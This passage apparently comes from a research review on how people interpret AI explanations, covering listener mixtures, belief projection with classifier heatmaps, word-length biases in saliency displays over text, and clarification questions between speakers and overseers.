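A speaker trained only on pragmatic listeners will drop words that some readers need. If the penalty for an extra word is 0.2, the speaker will say "blue", though "blue square" would be better for a group that includes those readers.

The evidence for modelling readers as a mixture of listener types is stronger than the evidence for training a system on that mixture. The studies by Franke and Degen and by Mayn examined how people play reference games, but didn't test whether a system trained on mixed listeners writes better explanations. Wright and Suhr's test gives some indirect support for fuller descriptions. People found 86.0% of targets when the speaker trained on success alone used about 18 words, and 75.5% when the gaze-trained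 distance speaker used four. But length alone doesn't prevent a literal reader's mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' test, longer descriptions usually produced more correct clicks but also more wrong ones. In Wright and Suhr's test, human descriptions averaged three or four words and worked better than every model's.

Readers also differ in what they know. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give the example of Mary, who explains a wet floor to two housemates. Bob knows about the hole in the roof but slept through the rain, so she tells him that it rained. Tom noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole, so she tells him about the hole. In their formal account, a statement explains a fact to somebody if, after accepting the statement, that person believes the fact and still has consistent beliefs. If Mary is wrong about what either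 man knows, her explanation to him may fail.

A system that is unsure what its reader knows can give an explanation that covers each possibility. Suppose Mary is leaving a note for whichever housemate comes down first, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be Bob. A note about only the rain works 70% of the time, one about only the hole works 30% of the time, and one that mentions both always works. But the longer note also tells each man something he already knows, which Chandra and colleagues found people try to avoid. The support for this approach is theoretical, since it comes from a logical framework by Shvo and colleagues.

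### Expecting the system to agree

Without other information, people tend to assume that a system will make the same judgement they would. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, call this belief projection. They showed people 89 photographs, each with one correct and one incorrect label, and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. They deliberately included many photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, so it was right on only 30.

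The 41 people who saw no explanation expected the classifier to be right on 73% of trials. Another 46 people also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. According to the researchers' theory, people compare such a heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves:

P(label | heatmap) ∝ P(label) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

P(label) is how likely people think the label is without a heatmap. Similarity measures how closely the heatmap matches the area people would mark for that label, and λ sets how much a mismatch matters. To measure similarity, the researchers had other participants draw these areas.

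Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that the classifier chose "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.2 to the area they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area they would mark for a quill. With λ = 3, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by about 6, which raises the probability of "quill" from 30% to 72%.

The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy across photographs. Much of that correlation may come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group without heatmaps, but adding the comparison of heatmaps significantly improved the predictions.

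Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. Accuracy rose by an average of 8 points across the 89 photographs but fell on 33 of them. If both effects stayed the same at other error rates, heatmaps would help overall only if the classifier was wrong more than about 18% of the time. At a 5% error rate, they would lower accuracy by about 2 points. An overseer might still accept that loss to catch more mistakes.

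Heatmaps may work partly by making people more suspicious of the classifier. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that heatmaps made people less likely to expect the classifier to choose the correct label, whether or not it did. A warning that the classifier often errs might have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues suggest using their theory to find promising explanations before testing them on people, but someone would first have to collect drawings for each image.

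### Long words and strong colours

Readers can also misjudge a heatmap over text. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* reports three studies in which people rated the importance of single words from 1 to 7.

| Study | People | Ratings | Source of the colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 50 | 7,500 | Random |
| German fact-checking | 25 | 3,750 | Random |
| English reviews, three displays | 60 | 9,000 | A standard explanation method |

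Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings in the first study, as it should, but word length affected ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. People also gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings, which suggests they confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why a full stop would be important. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* found the effects of word length and display order again with Wikipedia texts.

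These studies measured shifts in ratings, not how accurately people identified the most important word. A particular shade of red has no correct rating, so we can't tell how often the biases would make someone pick the wrong word.

The third study tested two ways to reduce these biases. Bar charts, which give every word the same space, removed the effect of word length. The second method adjusted the colours to offset the overrating or underrating of each word predicted by a statistical model of the earlier ratings. This flattened the trend in ratings as people saw more displays, but that trend wasn't statistically significant with ordinary colours in this study. The adjusted colours also distorted the effect of word length in a new way, and most other biases remained with both methods.

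The bar chart is therefore better supported than adjusting the colours. It also leaves the model's scores unchanged, whereas adjusted colours no longer show them exactly. An adjustment based on crowdworkers' ratings could mislead overseers whose biases differ from theirs.

### Asking which one

In conversation, people have a simpler way to deal with an unclear description. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe how the speaker and listener repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, likewise note that the ability to give a speaker immediate feedback is associated with better understanding.

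People readily ask for clarification when they can. In an experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student handed passers-by at Stanford a photograph of four kinds of flower and asked them to describe the colour of "this flower". When one kind stood out slightly, 55% described it immediately and the rest asked which one the student meant. When none stood out, only 15% described a flower immediately.

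However, people only ask if they notice the ambiguity. Suppose a question takes one minute and a mistake takes five minutes to undo. The listener who is 89% sure of the blue square expects to lose about half a minute on average if she doesn't ask, so she doesn't. If the speaker picks words at random, the true average is two and a half minutes, and she should have asked. A system could help by pointing out the ambiguity, but the models that Ali and colleagues tested often failed to recognise when they needed clarification.

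Follow-up questions also work better for objects than for causes. If an agent says that "the old backup" means the one from March, the overseer can look at the file and allow the agent to delete only that one. If she asks which step decided its answer, she gets another explanation, which may be no more faithful than the first. To check it, she has to experiment on the model, such as by removing the step or changing the input.
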